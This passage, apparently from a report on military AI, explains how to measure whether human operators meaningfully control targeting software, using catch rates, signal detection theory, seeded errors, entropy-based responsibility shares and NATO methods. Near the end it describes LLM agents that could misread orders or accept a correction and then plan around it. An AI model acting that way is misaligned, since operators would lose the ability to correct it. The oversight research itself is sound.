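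Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming them with information. India's delegate told the UN in October 2026 that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but the principle he endorsed was that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (*India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, News India Times, 2026).

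Governments could also make rules for the earlier stages. They could require a second, independent source for any warning of an attack, have staff tell leaders how often a model's recommendation changed when they reran the model, and have people draft at least one option before they see the model's. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a state followed such rules, because governments keep their warning systems and nuclear plans secret.

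## Measuring whether operators catch a machine's errors

Testers can know whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, even though experts may never agree on the right choice in a crisis. When testers know the correct answer, they can check whether an operator accepts the machine's correct recommendations and rejects its wrong ones. This test applies a performance standard. Testers could apply a legal standard by counting a recommendation as correct only if the attack would be lawful, though lawyers might disagree about some cases.

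### Four counts

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations about whether vehicles are launchers, and 950 are right. An operator accepts or rejects each one.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Machine is wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Testers can calculate four measures from these counts:

- agreement rate, the share of all recommendations she accepts: 980 ÷ 1,000 = 98%
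- catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations she rejects: 10 ÷ 50 = 20%
- false rejection rate, the share of right recommendations she rejects: 10 ÷ 950 = 1.1%
- team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right: (940 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

The last figure assumes only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one.

An operator who rejected 20 recommendations at random would also agree 98% of the time, and would probably catch only one mistake. The agreement rate is still tempting to use because it can be calculated from a log alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight of them reported agreement rates, which do not show whether people followed the advice when they should have.

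Low catch rates are common in experiments too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong AI advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them.

### The team against the machine alone

The operator and the software together are right 95% of the time, as often as the software alone. Her 10 correct rejections fix 10 mistakes, but her 10 incorrect ones add 10. When there are only two possible answers, an operator improves accuracy only if more than half of her rejections are correct. An operator who accepted every answer without looking would also score 95%, so team accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

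*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how the share of recommendations an operator accepts limits the team's accuracy. If the machine is 95% accurate and the operator agrees with it 98% of the time, the team's accuracy must lie between 93%, when all her rejections are mistaken, and 97%, when all are correct. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, the team's expected accuracy is 93.2%. An operator who cannot tell the difference never beats the machine on average. Even an operator with excellent judgement must make the team less accurate than the machine if she rejects more than 10% of its recommendations, because only 5% are wrong and so more than half of her rejections must be mistaken.

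This makes it hard to justify having a person review an accurate machine's decisions if accuracy is the only measure. But accuracy counts every mistake equally. By catching 10 of the machine's errors, the operator may have prevented strikes on 10 families in lorries, while her 10 mistaken rejections let 10 launchers go for the time being. Many people would prefer that result to the machine's, although both are 95% accurate.

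### What the operator would have decided alone

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two ways to rely on automation inappropriately. Misuse largely corresponds to automation bias, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse resembles algorithm aversion, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. In the example, the 40 accepted mistakes suggest misuse, and the 10 rejected correct recommendations suggest disuse.

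These counts do not show what the machine's advice changed. To find out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the method of the aircraft experiments, in which people answer before and after seeing the advice. Suppose the operator's first answers had been right for 910 of the 1,000 vehicles. Among the 950 that the machine got right, she was wrong about 70 at first and corrected 60 after seeing its advice. Among the 50 that the machine got wrong, she was right about 30 at first and kept her answer for only 10. Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from such figures:

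relative AI reliance = wrong first answers she corrected ÷ wrong first answers with right advice = 60 ÷ 70 = 86%

relative self-reliance = right first answers she kept ÷ right first answers with wrong advice = 10 ÷ 30 = 33%

Of the 40 accepted mistakes, she would have made 20 without the machine, and in the other 20 she gave up a right answer because of its advice. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically. It also matters for training, since lessons in recognising vehicles might prevent the first 20, but she already had the right answer in the others.

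Neither rate includes cases where the operator's first answer matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in those cases nobody can tell whether she relied on the machine or on her own judgement. The same problem makes the West Point figures for rejecting correct advice hard to interpret.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the team performs better than both the human alone and the machine alone. The operator scores 91% alone, the machine 95% and the team 95%, so her reliance narrowly misses this standard. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, using advice that was wrong for half of the reviews. When the advice came without explanations, participants corrected only 30% of their wrong first answers if the advice was right, but kept 72% of their right first answers if the advice was wrong. Their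 main problem was rejecting correct advice (disuse), whereas the operator's is accepting wrong advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real decisions people don't give a separate answer before seeing the machine's, and that those who do may stick to it. An armed force could still ask operators to answer first during tests.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An operator may miss a machine's mistakes because she can't tell them from correct recommendations, or because she can but wants very strong evidence before she rejects a recommendation. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems, and describes them as gathering evidence until they have enough to intervene.

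Here the "signal" is a wrong recommendation. Each recommendation gives the operator some evidence that it is wrong, such as a wheel count that doesn't fit a launcher. Wrong recommendations produce more of this evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which she starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If H is the catch rate and F the false rejection rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives these formulas for two bell curves of equal width:

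d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. For the operator, z(10/50) is −0.84 and z(10/950) is −2.31, which gives a d′ of 1.47 and a c of 1.57. A positive c means she is reluctant to reject.

The table compares her with four other operators who review the same 1,000 recommendations.

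| Operator | Agreement | Catch rate | False rejections | Team accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | none | none |
| Rejects 2% at random | 98.0% | 2% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Operator in the example | 98.0% | 20% | 1.1% | 95.0% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Same sensitivity, readier to reject | 86.3% | 60% | 11.3% | 87.3% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Higher sensitivity | 96.1% | 58% | 1.1% | 96.9% | 2.5 | 1.1 |

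The last two operators catch almost the same number of mistakes, but one also rejects 107 correct recommendations and the other only 10. An instructor could probably turn the operator in the example into the first of these just by telling her to be suspicious. Her catch rate would triple, but she would be no better at telling good advice from bad. Only a higher d′ would show an improvement in that ability. The formulas give no result for an operator who accepts every recommendation, because z(0) is infinite, and such an operator's record contains no evidence of judgement.

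*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations raised the share of cases in which participants relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell the two apart, had improved. If most advice is right, people can raise this share by accepting more of it.

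The criterion matters too, but the right one depends on how common mistakes are and how bad each kind of error would be. A low catch rate therefore does not prove automation bias. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out this calculation for an autonomous weapon. With 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, a rational operator wants strong evidence before rejecting one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a rational operator needs less evidence to accept something as a signal once the machine has raised an alert.

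Suppose, though, that accepting a wrong recommendation is 100 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. With a d′ of 1.47, an operator using the best criterion would catch about 97% of the machine's mistakes but also reject about two-thirds of its correct recommendations. A commander who takes civilian deaths that seriously would do better to give the operator more evidence, such as a second camera angle, than to tell her to be stricter.

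### Calibrated trust

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Testers can check this by asking the operator how likely each recommendation is to be right. If her answers average 99% but the machine is right 95% of the time, she trusts it too much.

If a machine were right 95% of the time, an operator who answered "95%" for every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated on average but have no idea which recommendations were wrong. Lee and See therefore also look for resolution, meaning that trust changes with the machine's capability, and specificity, meaning that trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, if the software is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 70% in fog, the operator's trust should drop sharply when fog comes in. She should also be able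 to trust the software's coordinates but doubt its labels.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that questionnaires asking only for a general rating of trust do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. They also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so even the better measures have rarely been tried on professionals.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

Every measure here except the agreement rate requires testers to know which recommendations were wrong. They can plant some wrong ones for this purpose. Airports have used such seeded errors for decades. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional images of guns and other items to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them.

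*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% better odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure a real skill. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images, so an operator who catches 90% of seeded errors may catch a smaller share of real ones.

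The airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. Nobody could have calculated d′, which also requires the false-alarm rate. To test targeting staff, testers would need to mix seeded errors with recommendations they know to be correct, and count how many of each the staff reject.

Screeners can also recognise which images are planted. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the system. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Buser's team also saw scores rise over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had become familiar with the images. Once most screeners scored above 90%, the test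 could hardly distinguish the good from the excellent.

A targeting error planted as a test could be easy to spot if its file lacked the usual edit history or if the mistake was absurd. Testers could make planted errors more realistic by basing them on mistakes the software has made, such as labelling a building as a barracks after it had become a clinic. But they could use only mistakes that somebody had discovered, which are probably easier to notice than the rest. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned a check that armed forces could copy. Screeners would examine both real and fictional threats, and researchers would compare their hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

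### How many errors a test needs

Without seeded errors, a test of accurate software takes a very long time. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, 5,000 cases yield 50 errors. At five minutes per case, one operator would need 52 eight-hour shifts to review all 5,000. If she caught 10 of the 50 errors, her measured catch rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 33%. Someone would also have to check all 5,000 cases independently to find the 50 errors.

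Seeding reduces the number of cases testers need, but they still need many errors to compare individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, required about 100 projected images per screener. Scores with consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 required 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener saw in that last half-year.

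Suppose a targeting staff plants errors in 3% of its recommendations, about the same rate as the airport, and each officer reviews 24 recommendations a day at 20 minutes each. An officer would need about 139 working days to see 100 planted errors, and many would have moved to another post by then. Twenty officers together would see 100 in about seven working days, which is enough to estimate a rough catch rate for the whole staff but not to rank its members.

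Testers could get results sooner by planting more errors, but officers would probably catch a larger share of these than of the rare mistakes in their normal work. Researchers attribute this effect partly to people needing stronger evidence before they report an error when errors are rare. Airports use the effect by permanently planting fake threats for screeners to find, partly to keep them alert.

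### Seeding a live system

Planting errors in a live targeting system is more dangerous than showing screeners fictional guns, because an officer who misses an error has approved an attack on something like a clinic. Software would have to withdraw the approval before it reached a crew, and if it failed, people could die because of a test. It is safer to plant the errors in a copy of the system that has no connection to weapons and uses a queue of old cases. Officers could work through the queue during ordinary shifts at their usual pace, though they might be less careful if they knew that the targets weren't real.

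Testing for errors of omission is even riskier, because testers would have to hide a real launcher from the display and see whether the officer spotted it in the original video. In a live system, the launcher might fire before the officer found it. A false missile on a working air-defence screen could make a crew shoot at nothing or dismiss a real missile as another test, so crews with only seconds to decide need to be tested in a simulator.

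Feedback can also mislead operators. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected image. Similarly, an officer who questioned a target and then learned that it was not a seed might think this confirmed that the target was sound. Testers could avoid this by telling her whether the target was a seed only after she has made her final decision.

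### Missing answers in war

Seeds show how operators handle planted mistakes, but a commander also wants to know how many of the machine's own mistakes operators catch during a war. This is hard to measure because often nobody finds out which recommendations were wrong. If an officer rejects a target, probably nobody investigates it further. If she accepts it, the strike may destroy the evidence, and staff may record the dead as fighters because the software had labelled them that way.

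These gaps can make operators look better than they are, and the effect grows as an armed force investigates fewer of its strikes. In the example, the operator rejected 10 of the machine's mistakes and accepted 40. Suppose investigators confirm all 10 of her catches but discover only 8 of the mistakes she accepted. The record then contains only 18 mistakes, and her catch rate appears to be 56% instead of 20%.

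An independent team could reduce the problem by re-examining a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations, with more time and without seeing the machine's output or the operator's decision. The team would need its own sources. At Minab, a second team that consulted only the main target database would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a military base.

Testers can show how much uncertain cases matter by counting them both ways. Suppose an operator caught 10 errors and accepted 980 recommendations. Investigators confirm that 900 of the accepted recommendations were right and 8 were wrong, but cannot decide about the other 72. The operator's catch rate was 56% if all 72 were right and 11% if all were wrong. A commander who saw only the 56% figure might keep a review procedure that the 11% figure would be a reason to suspend.

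## Measuring the human share in a decision

In a war, testers often cannot calculate a catch rate because nobody learns which of the machine's recommendations were wrong. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposes a measure that does not need this information. The measure compares the machine's recommendations with the final decisions and estimates how much of the variation in those decisions came from the person. Douer and Meyer call the result causal responsibility. "Human share" is a more modest name, since it is disputable whether this kind of influence amounts to responsibility.

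### Entropy and the human share

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a weapon engages half of the objects it meets, in no predictable order, an observer's uncertainty about the next one is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If it engages 95% of them, the uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, because anyone who guesses "engage" will usually be right. If it engages all of them, the uncertainty is zero. Where p is the probability of each outcome, the formula is:

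H = −Σ p log₂ p

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer knows something else, such as what the machine recommended. The human share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

human share = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. The Ys are the machine's measurements (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The human share is 0% if the Ys fully determine Z and 100% if they provide no information about Z.

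Suppose software recommends "engage" and "hold" equally often, and the operator follows 95% of each. The final actions also split evenly, so their entropy, H(Z), is 1 bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict the action with 95% confidence, which leaves 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The human share is therefore 29%. If the operator follows 99% of the recommendations, the share falls to 8%.

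Douer and Meyer use a simpler formula when the machine only makes a recommendation, Y, and the operator's choice, X, determines the outcome: [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X). In the example, this is (1.29 − 1) ÷ 1, which again gives 29%. The operator overrode only 5% of the recommendations, so the 29% is not the share of cases she decided.

### The model applied to autonomous weapons

Douer and Meyer imagine a weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or something that only resembles one. A human operator makes the final decision. She and the machine observe different features of the object; for example, she might use a camera while the machine uses radar. Each has a sensitivity, the d′ of signal detection theory. The operator knows how accurate the machine is and combines its recommendation optimally with her own evidence.

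In the main example, 20% of the objects are targets. The human share is below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times hers. The share is nearly 100% when the machine's sensitivity is less than a third of hers. When the two are equally good, the share is 40% to 60%. It rises to 60% to 80% when they are equally bad, because a poor machine's output gives her little reason to change her mind.

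The operator also relies less on a machine whose designers weighed errors differently than she does. Suppose its sensitivity is three times hers, but she thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers did. She will then hold fire on many objects it labels as targets. If her threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, the human share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

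The share is the same whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only veto it, because she has the same information in both cases. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The model supports "misleading" better than "futile", because a person with a share of 8% may still be worth having if her few overrides prevent strikes on ten clinics.

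### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

The model describes a perfectly rational operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether it also describes real people. In their first experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors who accepted or rejected items shown as rectangles. Defective items were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of good items, heavily for half of the students (d′ = 1) and less for the others (d′ = 2.3). A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified each item. Every student worked with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87%. They completed 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly for practice.

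In the second experiment, 30 other students did the harder task with two versions of the strong system. One had a threshold that suited the students' incentives, and the other had a threshold set to avoid missing defects, so it flagged about 80% of items, about half of which were sound.

| Students | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
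| Harder task | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier task | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier task | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Harder task, second experiment | Strong, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Harder task, second experiment | Strong, flags too much | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98 across the six groups, so the model ranked the groups well. It was much worse at predicting the size of the share when the system was far better than the student. In the simplified case above, a share of 12% means following about 98% of recommendations, and 46% means following about 90%. These students overrode the system much more often than they should have.

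The students' extra influence made the results worse. On the harder task with the strong system, the students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. The students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability. A commander who took 46% as a sign of healthy human involvement would be encouraging this error.

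Students judged their own contribution fairly well, with a correlation of 0.94 between perceived and measured values. But their ratings came from questions about how much they had used the system, not whether they would accept blame. In the first experiment, students on the harder task were also asked whether a human aided by the strong system "remains responsible". Their average answer was 4.3 out of 7, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people can feel they contributed little and still think a human is responsible.

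The experiments used Israeli students, mostly from engineering, who learned after every trial whether they had been right. Officers seldom get such feedback. Douer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model outside the laboratory, to a common fault in a dairy. The automation was so much better than the operator that the best policy was always to follow it, so the operator's calculated share was zero.

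### Influence without judgement

The measure can be tested on operators whose behaviour is known. Suppose the software again recommends "engage" 500 times and "hold" 500 times, and is wrong 25 times for each.

| What the operator does | Human share | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0% | 95% |
| Overrides 5% at random | 29% | 90.5% |
| Overrides the 50 wrong recommendations | 29% | 100% |
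| Overrides 25 right recommendations of each kind | 29% | 90% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 100% | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 5% |

The measure handles the first row well. Douer and Meyer mention an operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. She is in the loop, but her share is zero. However, an agreement rate of 100% would show the same thing, and in this balanced case the share depends only on the agreement rate. The share therefore cannot distinguish the excellent operator in the third row from the one who overrides at random.

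In the last row, every outcome depends on the operator, since without her the weapon would have done the opposite. Her share is still zero, because entropy measures how unpredictable she is rather than how much depends on her, and anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what she will do.

A reviewer's share can also fall because the software improves, even if she is as careful as before. Suppose an upgrade reduces the software's mistakes from 50 to 10, and she still catches all of them. Her share falls from 29% to 8%. If the software stopped making mistakes, her share would fall to zero, even if she spent twenty minutes on every file.

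The share also depends on which cases the log includes. In the earlier example, software displayed 12 of 400 vehicles and an officer approved strikes on 3. Across all 400 vehicles, her share is 38%. If the log contains only the 12 she saw, the software's recommendation is the same in every case, so it explains none of the variation in her decisions and her share is 100%. A staff that logs only the software's nominations could therefore claim full human control after rejecting just one, unless the log also includes an output that varies between nominations, such as a confidence score.

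A measure of quality has to show whether the person's contribution improved the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the expected loss that a signal could prevent if people used it optimally. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a similar idea to an experiment where a flickering face was one of the useful clues. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible value, people's unaided decisions 15%, and people's decisions with the AI's help 30%. People had considerable influence over the aided decisions, but much of the AI's information was lost. As with a catch rate, calculating these values requires knowing the right answers.

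### Stable behaviour, known probabilities and time

The formula assumes that neither the people nor the machines change their behavior during the period it covers. Suppose an operator follows 90% of recommendations in the morning and all of them in the afternoon, when she is tired. Her share is 47% in the morning and zero in the afternoon. An analyst who pools the whole day would find that the operator followed 95% of recommendations and had a share of 29%, and would miss that she stopped using her own judgment in the afternoon. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it stabilizes.

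Analysts must also know the probabilities or estimate them from a log. If an operator overrides 5 of 100 recommendations, her true override rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. In the balanced case, her share could be anything from about 12% to 51%. If a contract required a share of at least 25%, analysts would need far more than 100 cases to show a breach.

The original model leaves out time, so an operator with four seconds to decide and one with twenty minutes have the same share if they override equally often. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extend the approach to decisions that develop over time. They describe a "Responsibility Cliff", in which the human's causal responsibility is sensitive to changes in her ability to detect signals, such as when she tires. If they are right, a share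 measured with rested operators may be badly wrong at the end of a night shift.

### Causal share and blame

An average over hundreds of recommendations reveals little about one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* offers two other measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. In the paper's worked example, a system reports a signal, and that report alone would make a signal 72% likely. The person's own observation puts the chance at 1%. A rational person who combined the two would arrive at 8%, much closer to her own evidence, so by this measure she supplied 79% of the information.

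She rejects the signal, and it turns out to be real. Her choice scores 100% on the second measure, which rates how reasonable a choice was given what the person knew, because rejecting had the higher expected payoff. So even under Douer and Meyer's own approach, she had most of the causal share in a bad outcome but did nothing wrong.

Both measures have weaknesses. The first assumes that the person combined the evidence rationally, so if an officer never looked at the image, it would describe what a better officer would have done. The second depends on the units in which analysts express payoffs, and it is hard to say what the correct unit for a civilian's life would be. In another of the paper's examples, the worse of two similar options scores 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would lower that score to about 9%, even though the other option would still be better by the same proportion.

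Under comparative responsibility, a court can split damages in proportion to each party's contribution, and a causal share might help it divide the cost of an accident between a manufacturer and an army. Criminal responsibility usually depends instead on what a person knew and intended. An officer who follows 99.9% of recommendations has a causal share of about 1% in the balanced case, but that small share is not a defence if she approves a strike on what she knows is a working clinic full of patients.

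The measure also misses people whose decisions do not vary during the logged period. A commander who lowers a targeting threshold and leaves it there may add 3,000 names to a list, as in the earlier example, but his decision is constant, so it contributes nothing to entropy. Douer and Meyer are right that an operator who could add nothing should not carry all the blame. Dividing the rest requires examining who designed, tested and configured the system, and this bears on the responsibility gap more than the operator's percentage does.

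People also do not assign blame by causal share. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a system felt less morally responsible for a crash if they had only one action available, but their sense of responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. These results describe what people feel and do not show that their judgments are fair.

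### Asking what the person would have done

A counterfactual measure is based on what would have happened if something, such as the person's action, had been different. Chockler and Halpern define responsibility as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the person's action decisive. If a strike needs approval from two officers and both approve, either could have stopped it, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If only one approval is needed and both approve, N is 1 and each has a responsibility of one half. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), this definition predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than simpler models did. Douer and Meyer did not use it because it applies to known past actions, while designers need an average over uncertain future ones.

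This version can detect a veto that comes too late. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a lorry that hit a car braking at a yellow light. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to have prevented the collision by braking. Similarly, an operator cannot prevent an interceptor from hitting its target if the abort command arrives after the hit. But an officer who must approve every strike always scores 1, even if she approves every request without reading it, because she could have refused.

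The more useful test changes the facts and checks whether the person would then have stopped the action. This applies the idea of tracking to the operator alone. Testers could prepare 100 pairs of files, with the files in each pair differing in one respect, such as ambulance markings on the vehicle, and have the software recommend "engage" for both. They would then take the share of marked vehicles the operator spares and subtract the share of unmarked vehicles the operator spares.

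The score is the percentage of marked vehicles an operator spares minus the percentage of unmarked vehicles she spares. An operator who accepts every recommendation scores zero. So does one who overrides 5% at random, or one who always does the opposite of what the software recommends, because each spares marked and unmarked vehicles at the same rate. A careful reviewer who spares 90% of the marked vehicles and 2% of the unmarked ones scores 88 percentage points. Her score would be the same if the software were so accurate that she followed 99% of its recommendations in ordinary work.

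This resembles a test with seeded errors, but the pairs show more clearly what she responded to. She may reject a seeded error because she noticed an odd edit history. When both files in a pair have the same history, only the markings can explain a consistent difference in her decisions. Testers would have to show her the two files weeks apart, or mix them among many others, so that she did not recognise the pair. They would also have to keep the software's recommendation the same in both files, because if it changed with the markings, the test would measure the combined effect of her and the software rather than her part alone.

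The result covers only the facts that testers thought to change, and for some changes there is no agreed right decision. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that reasons do not always favour a single course of action. If testers raise the expected number of civilian deaths from two to three, one careful officer may stop the strike and another may not. The test works best with facts that clearly rule out an attack, such as a surrender.

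The size of the change needed to alter a decision also matters. An officer who stops a strike when one child appears on the screen is more responsive than one who stops only when there are twenty, although both would pass a test with twenty. For a similar problem in engineering, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) weights responsibility as 1 ÷ (1 + d), where d is the distance between what happened and the nearest change that would have altered the outcome. Testers could adapt this weighting, but they would have to decide how to measure the distance between scenarios, such as one child on the screen and twenty.

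After a real strike, investigators can give the original file to twenty other officers and a version with a clearly visible playground to another twenty, all under the original time limit. They cannot retest the officer who approved the strike, because she now knows the outcome. If nearly everyone in both groups approves the strike, the procedure leaves officers unable to respond to a playground, and replacing that officer would not fix the problem.

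## Composite scores, assessments and records of human control

Testing a single operator cannot locate a fault in the procedure, software or orders, so some researchers assess the people, equipment and organisation together. Their proposals include a collection of methods, a checklist, a toolkit and a score that combines six measurements into one number.

### NATO's seventeen methods

HFM-330, a research group within NATO's Science and Technology Organization, worked on meaningful human control for four years. Its final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO publicised it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

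Boardman and McNeish quote the group's working description of control, under which humans have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, either to cause an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. An officer who reviews targets cannot arrange all of this herself. Analysts have to supply a recent image, designers have to show her why the software picked the target, her commander has to leave her enough time, and engineers have to make sure that a rejection stops the strike. If any of them fails, she loses control through no fault of her own. This is a good reason to treat control as part of a system of people, machines and organisations, as the group does, rather than as a feature of the weapon or a skill of the operator.

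The report classifies control by who exercises it (one person or several), when (in real time or beforehand) and how directly. A commander who draws the boundary of a search area the day before has prior control, which she shares with the engineers who made the weapon stop at the boundary. The group also uses a "bow-tie" model that connects one person and one machine to the organisations and society around them. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) set out this model in an earlier chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*.

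According to Nordic Defence Sector, the report's 17 methods include design guidelines, measures of situation awareness, and training for organisations. The group does not claim that any of them works everywhere. Boardman and McNeish, who build on the group's work, list steps for every stage of a system's life. These include writing control into the purchase requirements, choosing training data that suits where the system will be used, reassessing a system when engineers connect it to others, and giving staff a way to report that they have lost control.

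These methods produce different kinds of result, so adding them together would make little sense. Checking a design against a guideline gives a yes or no, a training course gives attendance lists and exam marks, and a test of situation awareness gives a percentage. The summary of a NATO symposium on human control in information warfare still called for "robust evaluation metrics".

### Situation awareness and workload

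In the best-known test of situation awareness, which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, testers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what was going on. In a targeting exercise, they might ask where the vehicle was, how old the image was, which reports supported the label and what the vehicle would probably be close to in five minutes. They then score her answers against the simulation, giving her 18 out of 20, for example.

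Her score would be 18 whether her two mistakes were about the colour of a lorry and the number of a road, or about the age of the image and the clinic next door. A unit could also raise its scores by rehearsing the usual questions. The test has to be run in a simulator, because nobody can blank the screens during a real operation.

Many researchers measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, with 0 meaning perfect performance. In the original version, they also compare all 15 pairs of these factors and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person chooses a factor becomes its weight for that person.

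Suppose an officer with 20 seconds per target rates time pressure at 95, mental demand and effort at 30, performance and frustration at 20, and physical demand at 5. The plain average is 33. If her paired comparisons rank time pressure first, followed by mental demand, effort, performance, frustration and physical demand, the weighted score is 50. Neither total looks alarming, so a commander who sees only the total will miss the time pressure rating of 95.

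A low workload score is also ambiguous. An officer who has given up checking and approves everything unread has an easy job, so their score may look very good.

### How the Control Quality Score works

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a single score that software would update throughout a mission. The score is for AI agents, which are systems based on large language models that interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans, use software tools and coordinate with one another. Sahoo argues that operators can lose control of these agents in ways that were not possible with older machines. A drone that follows fixed waypoints, for example, cannot misread an instruction, or accept a correction and then plan around it.

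The score has six inputs, each between 0 and 1.

| Input | Formula |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 − average distance between what operators meant and what the agent understood |
| Correction | (actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change) ÷ target, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Belief | 1 − largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence ÷ largest tolerated gap |
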